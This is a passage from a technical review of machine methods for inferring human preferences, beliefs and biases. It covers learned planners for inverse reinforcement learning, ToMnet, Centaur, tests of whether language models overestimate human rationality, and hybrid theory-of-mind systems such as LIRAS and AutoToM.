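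The averages are less convincing. The researchers fitted separate preferences to the moves made before and after reasoning. In new states, the preferences from before reasoning predicted only 29% of moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Those from after reasoning predicted 45%. The belief–action gap may have fallen partly because the second set of preferences fitted the model's moves better.

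Before the model began reasoning in a new state, the probes identified its exact position only 35% of the time, even though it could see the whole grid, so a wrong reading may be the probe's mistake and not the model's. Even a correct reading shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Editing the internal activity to steer the model towards a particular move worked 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random edit. Inserting a sentence into the model's written reasoning to declare its second choice correct worked far better. The model switched to that choice in every case where it had been less than 70% confident in its first.

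Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure. They use evidence other than behaviour to separate the model's beliefs from its actions, but they infer its preferences from behaviour alone. If the model reliably chose what it liked least, they would infer the opposite of its actual preferences. A probe for preferences would avoid this, but it would be much harder to train than one for beliefs. The researchers could check the position probe against the model's true position in the grid, but there is no similar record of what the model wants.

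## Can a machine learn human biases from data instead of being told them?

An observer that assumes the wrong bias can misjudge what a person wants. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say she underestimated the work, but an observer that models her as a hyperbolic discounter might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night. A helper that believed this might delete her draft so that she could write it again. Since nobody can list every human bias in advance, the researchers tested whether a program could learn from data how a person plans.

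Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's biases, so Shah and colleagues had to make some assumptions. They first assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough, because someone who always seeks the lowest reward also plans consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

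### A network in place of the planner

In their program, a neural network models how the person plans. It takes a map and the reward on each square, and returns the probability of each action on each square. The network is a *value iteration network*, whose layers imitate the Bellman update. On a grid, this update computes each square's value from its neighbours, using the same rule for every square. The network learns the weights for this update, which can represent where the person expects each action to lead, and applies it ten times. The weights learned from an overconfident person, who underestimates the chance of slipping sideways, should therefore differ from those learned from a cautious one.

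Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The program measures how far the output is from the right answer, changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. The same procedure can change the network's inputs instead. To infer rewards from a person's behaviour, the program can keep the planner's weights fixed and adjust the reward on each square until the output matches what the person did.

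When the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Train the network on those tasks until it turns the known rewards into the person's actions.
2. Fix the weights. In every other task, adjust the rewards until the network reproduces the person's actions.

When it knows none of the rewards, the algorithm has four:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, and compute what an optimal agent would do.
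2. Train the network to imitate that agent.
3. Fix the weights and make a first estimate of the person's rewards, as if the person were optimal.
4. Adjust the weights and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Only the starting point of the second algorithm depends on the assumption that the person plans well. In the last step, training can move the network away from optimal planning if that fits the person's behaviour better.

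### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 simulated people. Six acted without noise: an optimal planner, the naive and sophisticated discounters of Evans and colleagues, a myopic planner, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The other six were noisy versions of these. The program received each person's complete policies in 8,000 random 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards in seven squares. In the version with known rewards, it also received the rewards for 7,000 grids and had to infer them for the other 1,000.

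To score the inferred rewards, the researchers computed the best plan under those rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected. The table shows their averages for all 12 people and separate averages calculated from their figures for each person.

| Model of the person | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
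| Network trained to be noisily rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned network, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned network, near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned network, no near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming either optimality or noisy rationality. But Shah and colleagues conclude that using an inexact network worsens results much more than learning the planner improves them. They base this on the optimal planner, where replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score from about 87% to 98%.

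Shah and colleagues' results support this conclusion only for people who act without noise. The exact planner did best for all six of these people, but it scored 8.7% for two of the noisy people and about 48% for two others. The network that assumed optimality did about as badly for the same people, so the low scores probably came from assuming that people rarely make random errors. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner that also estimates how noisy the person is. Such a planner might beat the learned networks, and it would need far less data.

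The table also makes the benefit of learning biases look larger than it was. An observer who knew only whether each person was noisy could have chosen the better of the two fixed assumptions for that person and scored 85.7%. The learned networks beat that score by 0.7 and 3.8 points. The version with known rewards gained more than 20 points on each of the two noisy discounters and 4 to 5 on the noiseless ones, but lost about one point on average for the other eight people. It therefore learned something useful about hyperbolic discounting but little about the other biases.

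Learning the biases of real people would be harder. They may plan differently in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has any one person's complete policy in thousands of situations.

### Better predictions, worse rewards

The researchers also measured how often each version predicted a person's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The learned network without a near-optimal start was the most accurate for all 12 people, at 69% on average, even though its inferred rewards were almost worthless. The exact planner was the least accurate. It averaged 24%, which is close to guessing among the five actions, yet it had recovered the best rewards for the noiseless people. (Several actions are often equally good, which keeps all of these accuracies down.)

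Training for accuracy doesn't rule out the sign reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which the network treats a high number as a reason to avoid a square. A network that starts out near-optimal has already learned to move towards high numbers before it sees the person's behaviour, so the numbers are more likely to keep their usual meaning.

### Networks that learn only to predict

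*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a neural network that learns from the behaviour of many agents to predict how a new one will behave. One part condenses the new agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes its character. Another part processes what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The last part combines the two results and predicts what the agent will do next. The researchers trained all three parts together to make these predictions accurate, without requiring the network to infer rewards.

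In one experiment, agents with different preferences moved through grids containing four objects. ToMnet's descriptions grouped the agents by favourite object, although it had no access to their rewards. The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a heavy penalty for every step, so these agents usually took the nearest object. If an agent had once walked a long way to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere, but its predictions were less certain for an agent that had taken the nearest one.

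ToMnet also found a pattern that the researchers had not noticed. Some of their agents could see only nearby squares and had no memory. ToMnet divided these agents into two groups, and the researchers then worked out that one group explored by following walls on the left and the other on the right. This shows that a program can discover systematic behaviour without being told to look for it. But ToMnet has no way of marking the behaviour as a limitation. It would give the same description to an agent that follows the left wall because it can't remember where it has been and to one that prefers walking that way.

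Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave ToMnet a version of the Sally–Anne test. An agent saw its favourite object but had to visit another square before returning for it, and the objects sometimes swapped places in the meantime. When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would return to the old location, even though ToMnet's input included the swap. In a broader test, ToMnet showed the same pattern when its training data had contained no swaps, though it somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents.

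To get ToMnet to output an agent's beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on reports from the agents themselves, which had learned to indicate where they thought each object was. They say this method probably won't scale, because an observer rarely has such direct access to others' beliefs. Later systems such as *ToMCAT* (2025), which models teammates, have reused the design for prediction.

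### Separating beliefs from desires

A recent successor to ToMnet represents beliefs and desires in separate parts of the network. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat or attend class. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that some are closed.

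The network estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten past trips. It estimates their beliefs by comparing those trips with five more recent ones, since someone who has stopped going to their usual cafe may think it has closed. It then predicts the destination using only these two estimates and the current path. A researcher can therefore change either estimate to see what the network would predict for someone with different beliefs or desires.

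After seeing half of a path, the network predicted the correct destination 36% of the time, compared with 35% for a Bayesian inverse planner that was given a model of how pedestrians choose their routes. When the whole path was visible, including the destination, the inverse planner was correct 93% of the time and the network 56%, partly because the network averages over all the steps and so gives the last one little weight.

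Changing the desires had a large effect. When the researchers substituted a desire for another kind of place, the probability of places of that kind rose by 13 to 34 percentage points on average. Changing the beliefs had much less effect. Marking the pedestrian's destination as closed reduced its probability by only 1.5 to 2.4 points, although a pedestrian who really believed this would not go there at all. The network was also poor at detecting false beliefs. It classified 76% of the places correctly as believed open or closed, but pedestrians never thought that more than five of the 24 were closed, so always answering "open" would have scored at least 79%. (Unlike that answer, the network did find some of the false beliefs.)

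The network learned from the simulated pedestrians' true desires, beliefs and goals, and Doering and colleagues do not claim it could have recovered them from behaviour alone. They also assume that people take nearly the shortest route to their destination. For real data, they suggest using the places people visit as evidence of their desires. This would bring back the smoker's problem, because the program would learn to treat a person's habits as their wishes.

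### Ten million human choices

The studies so far in this section used simulated agents, but a much larger project learned from real people. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They wrote the experiments out as text and trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the participant's choices so far.

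The researchers tested Centaur on participants it had not seen during training. Its average log loss per response was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that cognitive scientists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for the participant's actual response. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat the specialised model when the researchers replaced the spaceships in a familiar task's story with magic carpets, with a log loss of 0.51 against 0.61.

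Critics doubt that Centaur predicts choices the way people make them. In a news article for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reports objections that it can recall too many digits and respond faster than any person could. These objections matter for detecting errors, because a model without human memory limits can't explain the mistakes those limits cause. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* describes a Zhejiang University critique that Centaur probably learned patterns in the answers instead of what the tasks required. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) say that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

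Even if Centaur predicted every choice correctly, it would only show a person's policy (what they choose in each situation), not what they want. If it predicts that someone will turn down a coin toss to win $10 or lose $5, an adviser still can't tell whether the person really minds losing money that much or is overreacting to a small loss.

Centaur can still help researchers find out how people make decisions. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts of varying reliability had rated. Binz and colleagues used a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible rule, which was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not. In all of them, people had gone against the majority to follow a more reliable expert.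 A weighted mixture of the rule's two parts predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and it is simple enough for a person to understand.

Researchers could compare this mixture with the best way to use the ratings and call the difference an error. This assumes that participants wanted the better product, which is reasonable given their task. Many psychology experiments also give participants a clear aim, such as collecting points, which makes them similar to Shah and colleagues' known-reward condition. But researchers could use a planner learned from such experiments to infer what people want in the rest of their lives only if people make decisions there in the same way.

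### People who are still learning what they like

Two papers from 2026 examine how much an observer can infer using weaker assumptions about how well people choose, instead of a learned model of human bias.

People may choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. Someone new to a film service might try several genres before discovering that they prefer thrillers. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods would treat the early choices as evidence of stable tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees only the choices, while the person also finds out how good each one was.

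They first assume only that the person has *no regret* in the long run. Regret is the total reward of always choosing the best option, minus what the person actually got:

regret after T choices = T × R(best option) − Σ R(option chosen)

A no-regret learner's regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then simply assume that the person likes their most recent choice best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's total regret.

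Under this assumption, the observer can't learn how much the person likes anything else. A person who watches thrillers from the first day might find all other films dull or might like every genre equally. Watching thrillers involves no regret in either case, so no method can reliably tell which is true. This matters if thrillers become unavailable and the service has to recommend something else.

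The researchers then assume that the person is noisily rational at every step, but according to an estimate of their own tastes that gradually becomes accurate. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and converts the proportions p into rewards:

R(a) = (1/β) × [log p(a) − average of log p over all options]

If β is 1 and someone has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and dramas 10%, the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Early exploration distorts the proportions, but less and less over time. If the person picks the first 100 films at random and then settles into these proportions, thrillers make up 57% of the first 1,000 films.

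Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. If the person learns at a typical rate, the error falls by about half each time the number of choices quadruples. The guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option, and it is weak for options they rarely choose. A similar result holds when choices lead to new situations, as in a maze. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

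The guarantee covers ignorance that goes away with experience. It would not help with the smoker, whose settled habit would still look like a preference.

### Sets of possible rewards

The other paper avoids saying how people err and assumes only a limit on how much their errors cost them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give the observer several imperfect demonstrators who want the same thing. For each one, the observer keeps every reward function r that satisfies

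best possible value under r − demonstrator's value under r ≤ ε

where ε is the most that this demonstrator's mistakes could cost. The final answer is the set of reward functions that satisfy this condition for all the demonstrators.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the set contains the true reward function as long as every ε is large enough. The researchers also prove two limits on how badly the truly best behaviour can score under any reward function in the set. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour and their values of ε are small. The second requires only that every seriously wrong reward function is ruled out by some demonstrator's behaviour, even if none of the demonstrators are good.

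They tested the second case in a grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the others. The best policy under the inferred reward function fell short of the maximum by an average of 0.389 with one demonstrator, but only 0.043 with 20. For a standard method related to noisy rationality, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method has to account for most demonstrators walking past most of the portals. The researchers fixed this method's β at 1, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap.

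In a second test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators how to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each demonstrator could use only one of five tools correctly. The model scored a perfect solution higher than a nearly perfect one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% that would result from treating all solutions as equal.

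The set usually contains many reward functions, including one that values everything equally. The program chooses one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from behaviour known to be worse, such as acting at random. The program also needs the values of ε, which may be unknown in practice. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with large values and lowering them gradually while checking the results, because a value that is too low can rule out what the person really wants.

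The smoker example shows how much the conclusions depend on ε. Suppose the smoker values smoking at 0.2 and abstaining at 0.8. Smoking on 95% of days then loses an average of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 a day compared with always abstaining, so ε must be at least 0.57 to allow for this behaviour. If the two values must add up to 1, an ε of 0.57 rules out only reward functions that value smoking below 0.2, so the smoker could still prefer either option. This is less misleading than the confident wrong answer we get by assuming noisy rationality, but the observer would need other evidence to tell which option the smoker prefers, such as the behaviour of someone with the same preferences who makes different mistakes.

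## Do language models allow for human error when they infer mental states?

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five large language models from 2024 and found that they predicted people would choose much more rationally than they do. The models did this even though they learn from an enormous amount of writing about people, including their regrets, slips and bad decisions. That writing might have taught them to allow for human error without anyone programming a bias into them or training them on psychology experiments.

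### Predicting choices between gambles

The first test used choices13k, a set of about 13,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. Liu and colleagues asked each model what a participant would choose in 9,831 of the problems. They compared the predictions with people's choices and with a simple standard of rationality, taking the gamble with the higher expected value. By this standard, an 80% chance of $10 beats a certain $7 because its expected value is $8.

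The table shows the correlations when the models answered at once and when they wrote out their reasoning first.

| Model | People's choices, at once | People's choices, after reasoning | Expected value, at once | Expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
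| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. The reported errors imply that most participants took the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, after reasoning, predicted that choice in 97%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

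For GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning made the predictions far more rational but hardly more accurate. By one measure they got worse: the mean squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. Part of that error arises because the models gave the same answer every time after reasoning. If 60% of people choose a gamble, predicting that everyone will gives a squared error of 0.16. But the results were similar when the researchers asked the models for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble.

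Someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $11 may simply dislike risk, so departing from expected value is not always a mistake. The test therefore shows that the models mispredicted people, which is slightly different from failing to recognise their errors.

### Inferring preferences from choices

In the second test, Liu and colleagues reversed the question. The models saw what someone had chosen and judged how much the person liked one item, X. The task came from a 2017 psychology experiment with 47 choices between sets of sweets, or between sets of electric shocks. For every pair of choices, the models said which was stronger evidence of a preference for X.

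The rational answers come from applying Bayes' rule to the noisy rationality model. Suppose each sweet is worth 1 or 3 to the person, with equal probability, and β = 1. If they take X over A, the probability that X is worth 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.69. If they give up both A and B to get X, it rises to 0.78. Now suppose the items are shocks worth −1 or −3. Taking X instead of A raises the probability that X is the milder shock to 0.69, but taking X instead of both A and B raises it only to 0.57, because nearly anyone would choose one shock over two.

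After reasoning, GPT-4o ranked the sweet choices almost exactly as people had, with a correlation of 0.97. The rational ranking correlated at 0.95 with GPT-4o's ranking and at 0.98 with people's. With shocks, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.87 with people's and at no more than 0.74 with the rational rankings.

Liu and colleagues conclude that language models, like people, overestimate how rational humans are. This would explain why the models can seem convincingly human while predicting human behaviour badly. However, the evidence that this is an overestimate comes from gambles, and people may choose between sweets sensibly. Nobody recorded what the people in the 47 choices really liked, so the second test measures agreement with human judges, not accuracy. The researchers also had no data on how well people predict each other's choices between gambles, though they cite a 2006 study in which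 people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves.

### Do newer models choose more like people?

Most follow-up research measures models' own choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave several recent models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. The table shows how often they took the gamble.

| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
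|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |

The newer models followed expected value closely, and when the values were equal they usually avoided the gamble. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that models with reasoning switched on maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), four models matched or beat people on every decision task, often with strategies that people did not use.

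*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a four-parameter formula for risky choice to the choices of people and language models. People's attitudes to risk and probability resembled those of most models, but the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the choices of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and at 0.79 with people's. This suggests that some models differ from people more in consistency than in bias. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often give rational answers to questions about beliefs. According to *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), the large models in these experiments were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all from 2023 or 2024.

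*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) comes closer to the original question, because its models took the place of human participants in business experiments. The models reproduced the direction of the human effects but on average made more rational decisions. In one forecasting task, the researchers measured how far each forecast moved towards the latest figure, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). In a stable market, where the best value was 0, people averaged 0.59 and GPT-4 0.16. In an unstable market, where the best value was 0.94, people came closest at 0.89, while the four models ranged from 0.26 to 0.71. At least in this task, "slower to react" describes the models better than "more rational".

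These studies don't settle how well current models would predict people's choices between gambles. The 2024 models gave similar answers whether they were asked to predict someone's choice or to make the choice themselves. Newer models choose almost perfectly, so they may also predict that people will choose better than they do. However, a model that chooses perfectly could still predict that people will make mistakes.

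### False beliefs are a different test

Much of the research on theory of mind in language models uses false-belief questions like the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally looks for an object in the wrong place because she didn't see it being moved. To answer correctly, a model has to work out what Sally saw and then assume that she acts sensibly given what she believes. Someone who knows that an object is in a shop but puts off fetching it until the shop has closed makes a different kind of mistake. A model could answer every false-belief question correctly without being able to account for mistakes of this kind.

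*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models now often pass short versions of the Sally–Anne test but score below people when the stories are longer or have more characters. The researchers built a tool that translates each story into the *Planning Domain Definition Language* (PDDL), a standard format that lists the possible actions, the conditions for each and what each one changes. A program can then keep track of the scene. This improved scores substantially, which suggests that many of these tests mainly measure how well a model keeps track of events.

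Tracking events can still be hard for language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for belief stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly above chance on these stories, but extra training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated knowledge of the scene from knowledge of what a character believes. They moved an object while the character was not watching. Their program always gave the object's true location correctly, but gave the character's belief correctly only 22% of the time. Adding a separate record of what each character could see and hear raised belief accuracy to 99%.

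They also report scores on MMToM-QA, a set of two-choice questions about someone searching for things in a simulated home. GPT-5.4 on its own answered 98% of the belief questions correctly, about the same as people (97.5%). On questions about what the person was looking for, it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, while people scored 88.5%. A model that handles false beliefs well may therefore still fail to infer goals, even when the person plans sensibly.

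### From a description to a formal scene

Hybrid systems use a language model for what it does well, such as reading a description, and leave the inference to Bayesian inverse planning. One of the most complete is LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis), which Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. Given a written description of a scene, a short animation and a question about the agent, it does the following:

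1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model that handles text and images, turns the description into PDDL rules. If the rules are invalid, the program asks for new ones.
2. The same model lists the goals, beliefs, rewards and action costs that the agent might have, and says whether the agent can see the whole scene.
3. It looks at each frame of the animation one square at a time and records what is there. The program works out the agent's actions from the changes between frames.
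4. An inference program, Sequential Inverse Agent Modeling (SIAM), creates a hypothesis for every combination of goal, rewards, costs and starting belief. At each step it updates the belief in each hypothesis and multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observed action.

That probability comes from a noisy rationality model, where Q is the reward for reaching the goal minus the cost of the shortest route that begins with the action. If the agent is unsure about the scene, SIAM averages Q over the states the agent considers possible.

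A single sentence in the description can change the inference. In a version of Doors, Keys & Gems, gem B is in the open and gem A is behind two blue doors. The player walks up a few squares and turns right, although the blue keys on the left are closer. If each key opens only one door, people and LIRAS rate B as the most likely goal. If keys can be reused, a single key on the right opens both doors, and people and LIRAS rate A and B about equally likely.

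Some made-up costs illustrate the calculation. A player who wants B faces a total cost of 6 after stepping right and 8 after stepping left, so with β = 1 the player steps right with probability 0.88. A player who wants A and needs two keys faces costs of 18 on the right and 14 on the left, so the probability of stepping right is only 0.02. Seeing a step to the right therefore makes B about 50 times as likely as A, if the two were equally likely beforehand. If one key is enough, the costs for A are 10 on the right and 12 on the left. The probability of stepping right is then 0.88 for both gems, so the step gives no evidence about which one the player wants.

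Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS with language models that answered the same questions directly. The table shows how well each one's answers correlated with people's average judgements, including on Baker and colleagues' food-truck task. In the astronaut task, the observer infers what an astronaut wants to pick up and which ground is tiring to cross.

| Task | LIRAS | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone |
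|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Gems: one key per door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Gems: key and door colours must differ | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
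| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

A formal scene alone was not enough. When Gemini was given the rules and hypotheses it had written but had to estimate the probabilities itself, its correlation for food-truck beliefs was only 0.03. With SIAM, LIRAS came close to Baker and colleagues' hand-built model on beliefs (0.78), though not on desires (0.91). The comparison slightly disadvantages LIRAS, because it was also tested on the five scenarios that Baker and colleagues had excluded for not fitting a rational agent.

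LIRAS's advantage over o3 was large in some tasks but absent in others. Newer models may have narrowed it, since o3 dates from early 2025. The researchers also helped LIRAS by telling it which actions were possible and how big the grid was. Its method of reading a scene square by square would not work on ordinary video.

### Does LIRAS allow for bad planning?

LIRAS allows for false beliefs but not for systematic errors in planning. The instructions to the language model include the question "How rational is the agent?", which must be answered with a single number, the temperature, which controls how random the agent's actions are and defaults to 1. If the description said that the player never thinks more than two steps ahead, the file would have no place to record it.

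SIAM extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search but drops its agents' short and sometimes flawed plans. It scores each action by the shortest route to the goal, as if the agent had already found that route. Ying and colleagues cite Alanqary and colleagues' work on mistaken goals, plans and actions, but the agent in their own model makes only random errors. If a player wasted the only key on the wrong door, LIRAS would presumably make the same error as the noisily rational observer in that earlier work and infer a goal that the player could still reach.

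An earlier system by some of the same researchers had this limitation too. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to translate written descriptions of a game show into PDDL, and a planner to infer which trophy a contestant wanted. Over 18 scenarios, NIPE's answers correlated with people's at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 alone and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 alone. In one scenario, Alice walks four steps south, past a silver trophy three steps away and towards a bronze one five steps away. People and NIPE inferred that she wanted the bronze trophy, while both language models chose silver.

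The NIPE paper says that noisy rationality covers only "non-systematic deviations from optimality", and it leaves boundedly rational agents to future work. LIRAS widened the range of mistakes in one respect by modelling false beliefs, which NIPE did not. The language models also improved. GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation with people's when only a key of a different colour could open a door, but o3 scored 0.79 on a similar rule in the LIRAS tests.

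### Letting the language model judge the actions

Other hybrids use the language model instead of a planner to estimate how likely each action is. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the language model to select which mental states to consider. For a question about someone's goal, it may begin with the goal and the latest action. The language model proposes a few possible values for each hidden state and estimates probabilities, such as how likely the action is given a certain belief and goal. The program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

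If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or looks at an earlier action. It scores each version of the model as follows:

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental states)

Suppose two goals are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Adding the person's belief changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. With α = 0.1, the score improves by 0.43, so AutoToM keeps the belief. The rule rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct. An observer that confidently takes the smoker's habit for a preference would have no reason to consider temptation.

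Zhang and colleagues describe the agent as acting rationally, but no formula enforces this. If the language model predicts that people will make a certain mistake, its estimates can account for that mistake. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that it would predict too few mistakes.

LAIP, the system in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), comes closer to allowing for agents that choose in unusual ways. Its language model writes 20 hypotheses about an agent in plain sentences and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. In the paper's test, an agent walks past a Chinese restaurant to where it can see whether a Japanese one is open, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP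 gave this hypothesis a probability of 48%, while GPT-4o reasoning step by step without LAIP gave it 12%.

If the Japanese restaurant was open, the walk makes little sense. LAIP then gave only 0.3% to the same hypothesis and 42% to three others: that the agent chooses at random, that it isn't picky, and that its choice depends on its plans for after lunch. None of these hypotheses describes a systematic error, but the language model could propose one that does.

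In the smoker example, one hypothesis might be "enjoys smoking" and another "wants to quit but gives in". The language model might put the probability of smoking today at 0.95 under the first and 0.9 under the second, so another cigarette hardly distinguishes them. If the smoker also buys nicotine patches, which has a probability of 0.02 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, the probability of the second hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.96. Gelpí and colleagues did not try anything like this. Their standard of comparison was an observer that expects the agent to move randomly 1% of the time and otherwise to head efficiently for its favourite restaurant.

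On the goal questions of MMToM-QA, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5%, and GPT-4 alone scored 34%. On questions where the person had just updated a belief, GPT-4 alone scored only 2.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4 must have been making the same mistake almost every time. LAIP scored 80% on these questions but only 47% when the person had a false belief.

Liao and colleagues keep this kind of inference but control which evidence can affect it. In their example, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, and he looks there and finds nothing. If Jessica believed what she said, she was trying to help. If she believed the magazine was on the table, she was probably misleading him. Their system, PIP-ToM, records what each person could have known, then raises or lowers the language model's estimates according to whether that evidence supports them:

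new estimate = min(1, old estimate × adjustment)

The adjustment is above 1 for supporting evidence, below 1 for contradicting evidence, and 1 for irrelevant evidence. The table shows their results on MMToM-QA and on MuMA-ToM, whose questions are about social situations like Jessica and Kevin's.

| System | MMToM-QA: beliefs | MMToM-QA: goals | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7% | 32.3% | 63.6% |
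| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 69.3% | 81.4% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7% | 90.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0% | 49.7% | 85.5% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 91.3% | 94.6% |
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

PIP-ToM's lead over people on goal questions is small, and Gelpí and colleagues give a lower human score of 74% on these questions. The improvement comes from better records of who knew what. PIP-ToM does not change the underlying account of how people act, so it does not help interpret someone who knows the facts but plans badly.

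The construction robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* also replaces noisy rationality with a language model's predictions of what a person would do. In a pilot study, five people each built a structure with the robot. They needed an average of 5.2 steps when it inferred their goals and 6.4 when it did not. The probability that the robot assigned to the correct goal rose after each update, but there were only two updates per task. With so few people and such short tasks, the study can't show whether the language model predicted people's mistakes or only their sensible moves.

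The next table compares how the systems treat error.

| System | Source of action probabilities | False beliefs | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPE | Noisy rationality | No | No |
| LIRAS | Noisy rationality | Yes | No |
| AutoToM | Language model | Yes | Only if the language model expects them |
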